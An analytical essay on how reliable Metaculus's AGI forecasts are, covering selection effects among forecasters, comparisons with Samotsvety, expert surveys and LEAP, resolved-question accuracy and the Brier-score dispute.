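Epoch AI also found that AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains than other respondents on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. These included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

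Among the AI Digest's respondents, people who expected HLMI later also tended to forecast slower gains on benchmarks. The survey can't show which belief came first, since a person might expect early HLMI because they expect rapid progress on benchmarks. But as Epoch AI points out, somebody can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that this brings human-level AI much closer. Epoch AI uses the disagreement between Ege Erdil and the forecaster Eli Lifland as an example. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

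If Metaculus attracts people who expect AGI soon, its AGI dates would be earlier than those of a broader group, and its forecasts of next year's benchmark scores would probably be higher. The higher forecasts wouldn't necessarily be less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, the two groups scored about the same.

### How strong the selection would have to be

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus's AI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. A fairly small selection effect can shift a median. Suppose a quarter of a population expects AGI by 2031. If those people are three times as likely as everyone else to forecast on the question, they will make up half of the forecasters, and the median forecast will be 2031.

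Readers of AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey argued about whether concern about AI could have strongly affected who replied. One commenter objected that only 15% of the invited authors had replied and that people unconcerned about AI might have ignored the invitation. Another answered that a threefold difference in response rates seemed implausibly large. The invitation had described the subject only as progress in AI, and the biggest measured differences in response rate, such as between academia and industry, were about 1.5 to one. If 40% of respondents seem worried and worried people were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true share is about 31%.

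This reassurance doesn't extend to Metaculus, because its forecasters have to seek out the AGI question, whereas the researchers were emailed a paid survey. A threefold difference is therefore much more plausible on Metaculus, though nobody has measured it.

The results of expert surveys also depend on which AI researchers take part, because their opinions differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how large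 this difference is, but a survey that reached more company researchers could well produce earlier dates, closer to those on Metaculus.

In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years, while the Metaculus median was about six years away. Metaculus's forecast was thus between those of the company leaders and the wider research field. It was closer to the field's forecast at the 25% mark than at the median. The surveyed AI researchers gave HLMI a 25% chance by about 2032, five years after Metaculus's 25% date for AGI, while the medians were 16 years apart. Many researchers took early AGI seriously but also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that it would take much longer.

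### Whether Metaculus repeats EA opinion

If Metaculus's forecasts only reflected the opinions of people in effective altruism (EA), they should match those of EA-linked groups on both the dangers of AI and the date of AGI. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent records and close ties to EA, has published forecasts on both. Some of its members also forecast on Metaculus, including Lifland, one of its leaders, who was tenth on the old leaderboard that rewarded volume.

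Samotsvety and Metaculus forecast similar dates for AGI. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, though 80,000 Hours gives the 2030 figure as about 28%. A straight line between Hadshar's two figures reaches 50% in about 2042, two years later than the median date forecast on Metaculus in October 2022. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% with access to experts. That test is harder than the one on Metaculus, but Samotsvety's definition did not require robotics.

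In 2022 Samotsvety put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 25%, while a reader of its forecasts derived only 2–2.5% from Metaculus, but the two figures describe different events. Samotsvety estimated the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The Metaculus figure came from a chain of questions, starting with whether the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. Further questions were about the cause of such a catastrophe and whether it would kill almost everyone.

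Samotsvety's definition of catastrophe included AI takeovers that kill less than a tenth of humanity. This broader definition could explain a tenfold gap by itself only if about nine in ten takeovers were that mild, which few people who worry about takeover seem to expect. Samotsvety's figure also assumes no earlier catastrophe, which raises it, but not by much. If the chance of an earlier catastrophe were 10%, the unconditional figure would still be about 22%.

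Multiplying the answers to a chain of questions creates another problem. For example, a 30% chance of a catastrophe, a one-in-four chance that AI is the cause and a one-in-three chance that it kills nearly everyone give 2.5%. Different people may have answered each question, so the product might not be the view of anyone on the site. Small errors in each answer can also combine into a large one. The wording and the calculation probably explain some of the gap between 2.5% and 25%, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

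The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question from the ninth wave of LEAP, in which panellists forecast the chance that a catastrophe directly caused by AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population. Their answers would be a better comparison for Metaculus than Samotsvety's forecast of a takeover, because the question is closer to the Metaculus chain.

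More recent forecasts also suggest that Metaculus users worry less about AI than people in the EA and AI-safety communities do. Three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The Metaculus forecast is a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 were also more worried than Metaculus users, with median estimates of 5% or more for extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

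Part of that difference arises because the questions differ. The Metaculus question allows only five years and counts only extinction, which nobody could be rewarded for predicting correctly. Even so, a crowd that had simply adopted EA concerns about AI probably wouldn't give a lower figure than ordinary AI researchers.

Groups with links to EA don't always forecast early dates for AGI, either. LEAP's policy experts include staff from Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the institute that Wildeford helped to lead. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. Yet the panel's median date for AGI is about two decades later than Metaculus's. The XPT might have offered a more direct test, but Hadshar divides its participants by expertise, not by involvement in EA. The available comparisons are therefore consistent with Metaculus forecasters sharing the early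 dates common among people who follow AI closely, but not their level of alarm.

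## How accurate the AI forecasts have been

The resolved AI questions on Metaculus don't show that forecasters consistently predict progress too early, as they usually would if they shared an exaggerated belief in fast AI progress. Recent forecasts about mathematics were far too late, while a much-discussed 2023 forecast about general AI was too early.

### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

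Metaculus does not seem to have published an overall score for its AI questions since 2023. *AI forecasting in 2026* brings together its newer studies, but these compare AI bots with human forecasters, so the recent evidence comes from individual questions.

qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) is about a programming contest for school students. The median of its 41 forecasters was 28 November 2025, but the question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

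Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025), the median forecast for the best score before 2026 was 64.6%, based on only 14 people. According to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the record on the Center for AI Safety's list was still 38.3% in early February 2026. Metaculus may count scores that this list leaves out, but a gap of 26 points suggests that the forecasters overestimated how quickly scores would rise.

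The largest errors were about the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The first three forecasts in the table, from late 2025, come from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and related questions. The others come from Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by early 2025, and clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*.

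| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will someone solve the next problem? | September 2031 (middle half October 2028 to February 2036) | 61 | September 2026 |
| When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 | 21 | November 2026 |
| Will AI solve the next problem? | 38% | 230 | Yes |
| Will someone solve another problem before 2028? | 58% | 182 | Yes |
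| Will AI solve a problem before July 2025? | 1% | 73 | No |

The median for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late, even though the proof was only about a year away. The five forecasts are not independent tests, because the same jump in AI's mathematical ability explains all three late-2025 misses. The forecasts also contradict each other. One group of Metaculus users gave a 58% chance of a solution before 2028, while a later group gave a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

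Official resolutions may take longer. According to MathWorld, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled on 11 September but still lists it as active. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question could stay open well after the proof. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

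### Why resolved date questions look too late

Date questions resolve only when the event happens, so questions about events that happen early resolve first. Suppose Metaculus had opened 100 date questions at the start of 2021, and each event was equally likely to happen in any of the next 40 years. Forecasters who knew this would have given the end of 2040 as their median for each question. By the end of 2026, about 15 of the events would have happened, all long before that median. Judging by those 15 alone, the forecasters would seem to predict events too late, even though they had assigned the correct probabilities.

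This is a reason to discount the olympiad and Riemann results. Questions with fixed deadlines avoid the problem because they get an answer whatever happens. On the three fixed-deadline questions above, forecasters favored the correct outcome twice and apparently expected too much of AI on the exam.

Unresolved questions can reveal the opposite error. In March 2023, Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) reported a median forecast of around the middle of 2025 for weakly general AI. The question was still open in the second half of 2026, so that forecast was more than a year too early. The median had been 2028 in October 2022. Forecasters brought it forward by about three years around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and later moved it most of the way back.

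The criteria explain part of the delay. The system must score well on a school mathematics exam after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. AI companies have little reason to build a system under those restrictions, so the question can stay open while models pass much harder tests.

Early in 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the harder question. Later that year, the medians were September 2027 and November 2030. Forecasters evidently came to think their earlier dates were too late, but nobody can score that judgement until the questions resolve.

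### Dillon's review of 2021

Dillon also compared the outcomes of 259 Metaculus AI questions with the forecasts as they stood a quarter of the way through each question's life.

Sixteen resolved numeric questions were clearly relevant to the speed or safety of AI. Eight resolved as faster or less safe than predicted, and eight as slower or safer. Only two answers fell inside the forecasts' middle 50% range.

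If those ranges had been the right width, about eight answers would have fallen inside them, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 in 480, assuming the questions were independent. The forecasters were therefore much too confident, but they didn't consistently guess too high or too low. Both answers inside the ranges were counts of research papers, which people can forecast fairly well by extending a trend. Other answers depended on events that had little to do with AI research, such as bitcoin miners driving up the price of graphics chips.

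Sixteen questions are enough to show overconfidence this severe, but too few to rule out a bias toward expecting slower or faster progress. The surprises split evenly, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share of "faster" surprises runs from about 25% to 75%, so one direction could be up to about three times as common as the other. Dillon also treated "faster" and "less safe" as the same direction, so the count doesn't measure only timing.

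On yes/no questions, the community overestimated how many developments would happen by a deadline. It expected about 17 of 41 to happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of so few if the forecasts were right and the questions were independent. The true chance is higher, because one slow year for AI could affect many questions at once.

This pattern could come from a shared belief in fast progress or from a general habit of overestimating the chance that things will happen. Hoga and Lehmann found the same overestimation on Metaculus questions about all sorts of events, very few of them about AI. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of anything particular to AI forecasters.

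Dillon also worked around the selection problem with date questions by including those that had not yet resolved. Of 41 date questions, seven had resolved, six of them early. Dillon grouped all 41 by the probability forecasters had given each of resolving by that point. Eleven had a probability of at least 25%. Even using the lowest probability in each group, about six of those eleven were expected to have resolved, but only four had. Comments on one of the others suggest that it perhaps should have been resolved too, so the results show at most a slight tendency to expect events too soon.

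Many outcomes were missing from the review. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he hadn't. The review had so few resolved questions that 40 more could have changed any of these results.

### Benchmarks, chips and papers

A larger set of questions comes from a cash-prize tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, using the Metaculus prediction when each question closed. Prieto found no overall bias in these predictions towards fast or slow progress.

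The forecasts were balanced overall, but they erred in opposite directions on different topics. Forecasters underestimated how much AI models would improve on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of new papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though this could be due to chance.

Benchmarks measure what AI can do more directly than the other measures, so a crowd with an exaggerated view of AI should have overestimated benchmark results too. Some of the other measures are weak evidence about AI. Prieto points out that one question series tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that short-term paper counts may rise and fall with conference deadlines.

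When the forecasts were too high, the true answer was more often below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Dillon found the same overconfidence.

Prieto also looked at an earlier set of 34 resolved questions, which Metaculus had given to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found no tendency to expect events sooner there either, although these forecasts should have shown one if concern about AI had that effect. However, the set is small, and most of the questions in the main tournament came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

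### The "near chance" dispute

After analysing data on thousands of Metaculus questions, Vasco Grilo concluded in March 2023 that the community prediction performed close to randomly on AI. Its Brier score was 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 on all subjects. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% on every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

Grilo reported in a comment under Leong's post that, a year before resolution, the community prediction scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than always saying 50%. It did better on 334 questions about all subjects, scoring 0.145. In the same discussion, Guy Raveh argued that the site's AGI dates were no more informative than a coin flip between two periods. Grilo didn't agree that readers should ignore them.

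In a reply published on 30 May, three Metaculus staff members objected that Grilo's category included only some of the site's AI questions (Metaculus, 2023). On all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, they calculated a Brier score of 0.207 for the community prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus prediction. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

For 88 numeric questions, the staff used the continuous ranked probability score. If an answer can be anything from 0 to 100, a forecaster's curve implies a probability that it will be below 10, below 20 and below every other number in the range. Each of these is a yes/no forecast, and the score is the average of their Brier scores. If a forecaster is certain that the answer will be 50 and it turns out to be 60, the yes/no forecasts are wrong only for the numbers in between, which are a tenth of the range, so the score is 0.10.

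The community prediction scored 0.096, about what a forecaster would score by being certain of one number and missing by a tenth of the range. A flat forecast, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, scored 0.172. The staff estimated that luck alone would produce an advantage this large less than one time in a thousand.

The numeric result is good evidence that the forecasts contained information, but a flat forecast is easy to beat. Question writers choose the range, and often nobody thinks the ends are as likely as the middle. The score also penalizes overconfidence only lightly. Prieto used a log score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for giving the true answer almost no probability. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat one on that measure, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". The average score was 0.701, compared with 0 for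 a flat forecast and 2.17 for the site's numeric questions overall. The comparison with the site average is somewhat harsh, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved.

The staff's case on yes/no questions is weaker. They simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They argued that well-calibrated forecasts on hard questions could therefore score 0.207. But calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

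Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline when most questions resolve "no". Metaculus has since reported that 70% of the questions on its main feed do. If the AI questions had the same mix, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, almost exactly the community's result. In Grilo's category, where about 36% had resolved "yes", always giving that percentage would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. Forecasters couldn't have known these percentages exactly in advance. Still, the comparison suggests that the community prediction added little on yes/no AI questions, though the Metaculus prediction did better.

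Metaculus sells forecasting services, so its staff had an interest in the result, and they also chose the questions and the baselines. When a reader pointed out the conflict of interest and asked for the data and code, the staff directed the reader to the site's public data and offered to share the code. Dillon had earlier calculated a very similar Brier score, 0.203, so the staff's figure is credible even if their description of it is generous.

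### From short questions to AGI

Most of this record concerns the near future, while the median AGI forecast is about four years away. Half of Dillon's yes/no questions lasted 77 days or less. In March 2023, Grilo found only one resolved AI question with a forecast from three years before the outcome. Across all subjects, only eight resolved questions had a forecast from five years before, and on those the community prediction scored 0.278, worse than always forecasting 50%.

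Prieto found no drop in accuracy from questions less than a year ahead to those about two years ahead. That is mildly encouraging, but the scores were low for both groups. Forecasting a few months ahead is also a somewhat different skill from forecasting AGI. A forecaster can often extend a recent trend to the end of the year, while a date for AGI depends on whether the trend will last and whether progress on tests will lead to a system that can do everything the question requires.

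Very few of the resolved AI questions are close precedents for that. Winning a gold medal in a programming contest and proving a theorem each require one ability. Many other questions in the staff's analysis were about company funding, new laws or the popularity of research topics. The staff acknowledged that a good record across these questions wouldn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

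The AI Digest's 2025 survey also suggests that people can forecast benchmark results well and still misjudge other AI trends. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public interest in AI.

Dillon's method would test the long-range forecasts better than any list of striking hits and misses. Someone could take every AI date question open in, say, January 2023, add up the probabilities forecasters gave at the time to each event happening by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number that happened. This would include events that haven't happened yet, so it wouldn't favour early ones. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for this period.

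## Whether the AI numbers show crowd wisdom, expert opinion or a community's view

Nobody can yet check a forecast date for AGI against an outcome, so people who quote the Metaculus median have to make an assumption about the forecasters. They rarely state it, but it often affects what they call the forecasters.

### What people call the forecasters

In July 2023, a headline in The Decoder announced human-like AI by 2026 and accurately called Metaculus a "forecasting community". But the headline left out the word "weak", which was misleading because the question was about a weak form of general AI.

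In a March 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd classed Metaculus as "expert forecasters", along with the superforecasters of 2022 and Samotsvety. His other two groups, company leaders and published researchers, were "AI experts". He said at the start that nobody has the expertise to say when AGI will arrive, and he criticised all five groups. He still gave each some weight and summarised the result as what experts think. Readers of that summary alone wouldn't learn that anyone can join Metaculus by registering on its website.

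In their April 2026 review, written mainly for American policymakers, Sarma and colleagues treat Metaculus forecasters as a crowd, as a kind of expert and as a possibly one-sided group, all within a page. They discuss Metaculus under the heading of crowd forecasting and prediction markets, and support the approach with research in which the combined forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. Yet Metaculus doesn't test people for skill before it counts their forecasts. They also warn that participants may lean towards particular technologists. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of the four human authors, who checked and revised it, so the labels may reflect how people usually write about Metaculus more than a considered judgement.

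*Timelines to AGI*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, lists estimates of how long AGI will take. The first is Metaculus's 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027. The next two are from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whom the page identifies as winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Metaculus entry doesn't identify the forecasters, so a reader could easily take all three for expert estimates.

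### The argument for expertise

Anyone who treats the median AGI forecast as expert opinion assumes that forecasting is a skill separate from knowledge of a subject, that Metaculus forecasters have this skill, and that it carries over from predicting next year's elections to predicting an event without precedent. If all three assumptions are true, the median deserves about as much respect as a specialist's judgement.

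Todd accepts that forecasting is a separate skill. He argues that someone can publish AI papers by knowing one type of algorithm very well, without being good at judging trends across the field. For example, the AI researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, but Todd says it could certainly do so by 2024. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety thinks that most AI experts have incoherent views on the subject because they don't consider forecasting very powerful AI their job.

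Metaculus forecasters' skill is harder to show, because nobody selects them. Todd writes that all three of his forecasting groups were selected for being good at predicting current events in the near term, but that is true only of the superforecasters and Samotsvety, which mostly invited people with strong records.

The combined forecast could be called expert because it has been accurate on most subjects, even though many of the individual forecasters aren't. This argument is good for elections but weaker for AI, where the combined forecast has done much worse. The word "expert" would fit Metaculus's Pro Forecasters better, or the discontinued Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records.

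Todd's "expert forecasters" are experts in predicting near-term events rather than in AGI. He doubts that their skill carries over, because people who are good at predicting near-term events may not be good at predicting radically new ones.

### What Epoch AI's weight of 0.23 means

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo argued on the EA Forum that readers shouldn't ignore Metaculus on AI, partly because Epoch AI had given the Metaculus forecast a weight of 0.23. Readers could easily mistake this weight for a grade or a probability.

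Epoch AI reviewed five forecasts of AGI that were based on judgement instead of an explicit model. Two came from individuals: Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Eight Epoch AI staff members each rated how likely every source was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people.

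| Forecast | Average weight | Range among the eight staff | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 2059 |

Five equally trusted sources would each have received 0.20, so the staff trusted Metaculus slightly more than the average source on the list. The weights measure only relative trust, so equally trusted sources would each have received 0.20 even if the staff had considered them all nearly worthless. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally and described the accuracy of Metaculus's long-term AI forecasts as unclear.

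Metaculus's weight also made little difference. Epoch AI combined the five forecasts into a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Without Metaculus, and with the other weights scaled up, the chance would have been about 55%.

According to Epoch AI, Samotsvety and Metaculus received high weights because most of the staff knew both sources and trusted their forecasting ability relatively highly. That trust may have been well founded, since people who follow forecasting closely see whose forecasts turn out right. But much of the weight went to a small circle with close ties to effective altruism. Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky together received 0.69, compared with 0.08 for the survey of 738 AI researchers.

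Epoch AI described all of these as forecasts by experts or teams of experts. The Metaculus team was 314 people who chose to answer the question. The weight of 0.23 is good evidence of Metaculus's reputation among eight people who study AI trends, but it isn't independent evidence that the forecast was right.

### Is the crowd too casual?

The case for crowd wisdom doesn't need experts, only forecasters who have different information and whose mistakes largely cancel.

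One defence of this idea came from Molly Hickman, a technical product manager at Metaculus who was giving a personal view. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argued that probabilities are useful even for events with no precedent. It compared the crowd to an ensemble model, which combines the results of many separate models into one.

The main example in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The question opened on 11 December 2021. Four days later, when 100 people had forecast, the community prediction was 34%. It reached 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

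The crowd was clearly useful there, but forecasters got fresh news about troops and diplomacy every week. People who forecast the date of AGI have much less direct evidence.

When Samotsvety (2022) published its AI forecasts in September 2022, Lifland explained in a footnote that he gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight, mainly because the site encouraged people to make very shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions. He guessed that probably fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on whether AI systems might take power from humans. He added that Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who makes an account, not from a select group of high performers.

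The 20% is Lifland's guess, though he was near the top of the site's leaderboard and knew its users' habits well. He also had a stake in the comparison. He ranked sources of AI risk forecasts by how far he would defer to them and put his own team second, above other superforecasters, while admitting that he was biased. Metaculus has since replaced the points system that rewarded shallow forecasts.

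Carlsmith's report is also an odd test of who is well informed about AGI dates, because it is mainly about danger. Someone who has followed chip production for ten years may be well informed about when AGI will arrive without having studied how an AI might seize power. Lifland asked only for equivalent work, so that person might pass. But if Lifland had mainly risk forecasts in mind, the share of people who are well informed about dates could be higher than 20%.

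Even if most forecasters spend only two minutes on the question and miss by decades, the median may still be good if some guess too early and others too late. Lifland's objection is strongest if people who haven't studied the question tend to rely on the same source, such as the median Metaculus shows them.

Casual forecasters can also outweigh careful ones. Suppose a fifth of the forecasters have studied AI closely and all expect AGI in 2045, while the other four-fifths give dates spread evenly between the start of 2025 and the start of 2035. If each person gives a single date, the median is early 2031. Without the careful fifth, it would be the start of 2030, so they move the median by little more than a year.

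Samotsvety's forecasts are some evidence that forecasters can read the same material and still disagree widely. Most of the team had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. Their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 still ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and their estimates of the chance of AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%. Despite this disagreement, they could still have shared some errors.

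### Noise or a rough average?

Grilo quoted the weight in an EA Forum discussion that began with a post by Leong, who found Metaculus's early dates concerning and wondered whether they were the "fire alarm" for AGI. Guy Raveh downvoted the post, saying that such forecasts were no more reliable than chance and that people shouldn't defer to them.

Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant. He said that if it meant spreading the probability of AGI evenly over all future years, Metaculus was obviously better than chance. Raveh replied with his comparison to a coin flip between two periods. He said he had rough views about AGI but didn't find it helpful to turn them into probabilities, and he couldn't think of any default distribution to compare Metaculus with.

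Any median, however well informed, divides the future into two equally likely periods, so the coin-flip comparison is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The information is in the date that separates the periods. A crowd with a median of 2030 disagrees sharply with one at 2060, and at most one of them can be about right. To defend his claim, Raveh would have to show that the median date is unrelated to when AGI will arrive. The weak record on yes/no AI questions makes it reasonable to suspect this, but the numeric forecasts did contain information.

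Mukobi thought of the forecasts as rough averages of what informed individuals would think. In the same comment, he said it was useful to see how "that community's predictions" had changed over time. An average of informed opinion is something close to expert opinion, while a community's predictions can be worth watching even if they are wrong. If Lifland's guess is right, most of the forecasters weren't well informed, so the second description is safer.

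Neither Raveh nor Mukobi wanted readers to defer to Metaculus, so in practice they disagreed less than it seemed. Mukobi advised readers to work out their own view first and then compare it with the forecast.

David Mathers objected in the same discussion that the questions are about technical tests that matter little in themselves. A crowd could predict the test results exactly and still mislead readers about the economy.

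### From interest in AI to a biased number

Todd suspects that Metaculus's AGI forecasts come from people who are "unusually into AI". He gives no data, but it would be surprising if he were wrong, because people without much interest in AI have little reason to answer the question. His suspicion doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the median. A full argument would need four premises:

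1. People who are interested in AI are more likely than others to forecast on the AGI question.
2. They expect AGI earlier than other people do.
3. Their dates are not earlier because they know more.
4. Metaculus does not correct for the difference when it combines the forecasts.

It would follow that the median is earlier than one from an equally well-informed group without that special interest.

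Metaculus almost certainly makes no such correction, and other groups give later dates, so the median is unrepresentative. The main disagreement is over whether the forecasters' knowledge explains their early dates, which determines whether the median is also biased.

People who follow AI closely may know more about it. Todd's summary lists the forecasters' interest in AI among their strengths and their apparent selection for that interest among their weaknesses. But selecting for interest can also select for expertise, as when a hospital consults cardiologists about heart disease.

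The results of the past 18 months support this reply. Todd found in October 2026 that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. He is also one example of someone with a strong interest in AI who expected too little of it. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing the hype, but his projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

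But a belief in fast progress may be what first drew people to AI. Someone might have read an essay in 2018, concluded that AGI would arrive by 2030 and started following AI research as a result. That person may have learned a great deal since, but they settled on the date before learning it, and they may have read mostly authors who share their belief.

The early forecasts on the Metaculus question are evidence against the idea that the crowd came because it believed AGI was near. Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median in 2020 was about 2070. That was later than the date AI researchers gave in the 2022 survey, which was about 2060 for machines that could do every task, although the definitions differ.

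The median then fell to around 2040 by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI counted only 314 forecasters at that point, so the roughly 1,600 people who have joined since can't have caused the change. Some of the 314 may have joined in 2021 or 2022 with early dates already in mind, so individuals didn't necessarily change their opinions. Still, the simplest explanation is that people saw AI improve faster than they had expected.

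The counter-reply is more plausible for the later forecasters. People who joined the question after 2022 did so when AI was constantly in the news and belief in fast progress was a much more common reason to be interested. They make up more than four-fifths of everyone who has answered it. Metaculus could test the idea by comparing newcomers' first forecasts with the forecasts that long-standing forecasters made in the same month. If the newcomers' dates were much earlier, that would suggest that new people brought the early dates with them, though they might also know more.

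### Whether effective altruism makes the difference

Samotsvety's forecasts offer a small test of whether interest in AI or membership of the effective altruism (EA) movement matters more. To reduce concerns about in-group bias, Lifland calculated separate results for the five of its 11 forecasters who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining Samotsvety. Most of the five had hardly engaged with the movement.

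| Question | All 11 forecasters | The five less involved in EA |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The five less involved forecasters were slightly less confident than the full group of 11 that AGI would arrive within 20 years, and slightly more confident that it would arrive this century. They were much less worried about its effects. Since the full group includes these five, they must have differed even more from the other six.

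Five people are too few to settle the question, and they belonged to a team that had discussed Carlsmith's report together. But the pattern matches the comparisons between Metaculus and other groups, in which Metaculus forecasters gave early dates, as people who follow AI do, but did not share their alarm. If a particular community has influenced the AGI median, it may well be the broad group of people who follow AI closely, which includes effective altruists but is not limited to them.

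### Critics from outside

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of the community argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. Their essay is about forecasts of human extinction, not dates for AGI. They argue that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, but give no figure for the overlap. They also argue that someone who thinks AI could cause extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting, and add that this doesn't make individual forecasters biased.

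Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that almost nothing that happens before an extinction could correct a forecast of one, so they suspect that forecasters largely keep the opinions they started with. By contrast, a few elections would expose the bias of a community of election forecasters who always favoured incumbents.

This applies less well to AGI dates. New models and test results arrive every few months, and the Metaculus median has moved by about 40 years since 2020, so the forecasters have not kept the first arrivals' opinions. It also doesn't fit the site's forecast of a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI, which is lower than many AI researchers' estimates for similarly bad outcomes.

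AI as Normal Technology argues that even the 1% could be far too high without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore almost no evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a far smaller one.

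Hickman, a Metaculus employee, wrote the essay in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had objected that forecasts of AI risk might come out differently if someone repeated the exercise. Hickman considered that an advantage, because changes in the crowd's estimate show how people respond to new evidence. Hickman also argued that if Metaculus is consistently more accurate than others about the pace of AI progress, its community probably understands what drives that progress.

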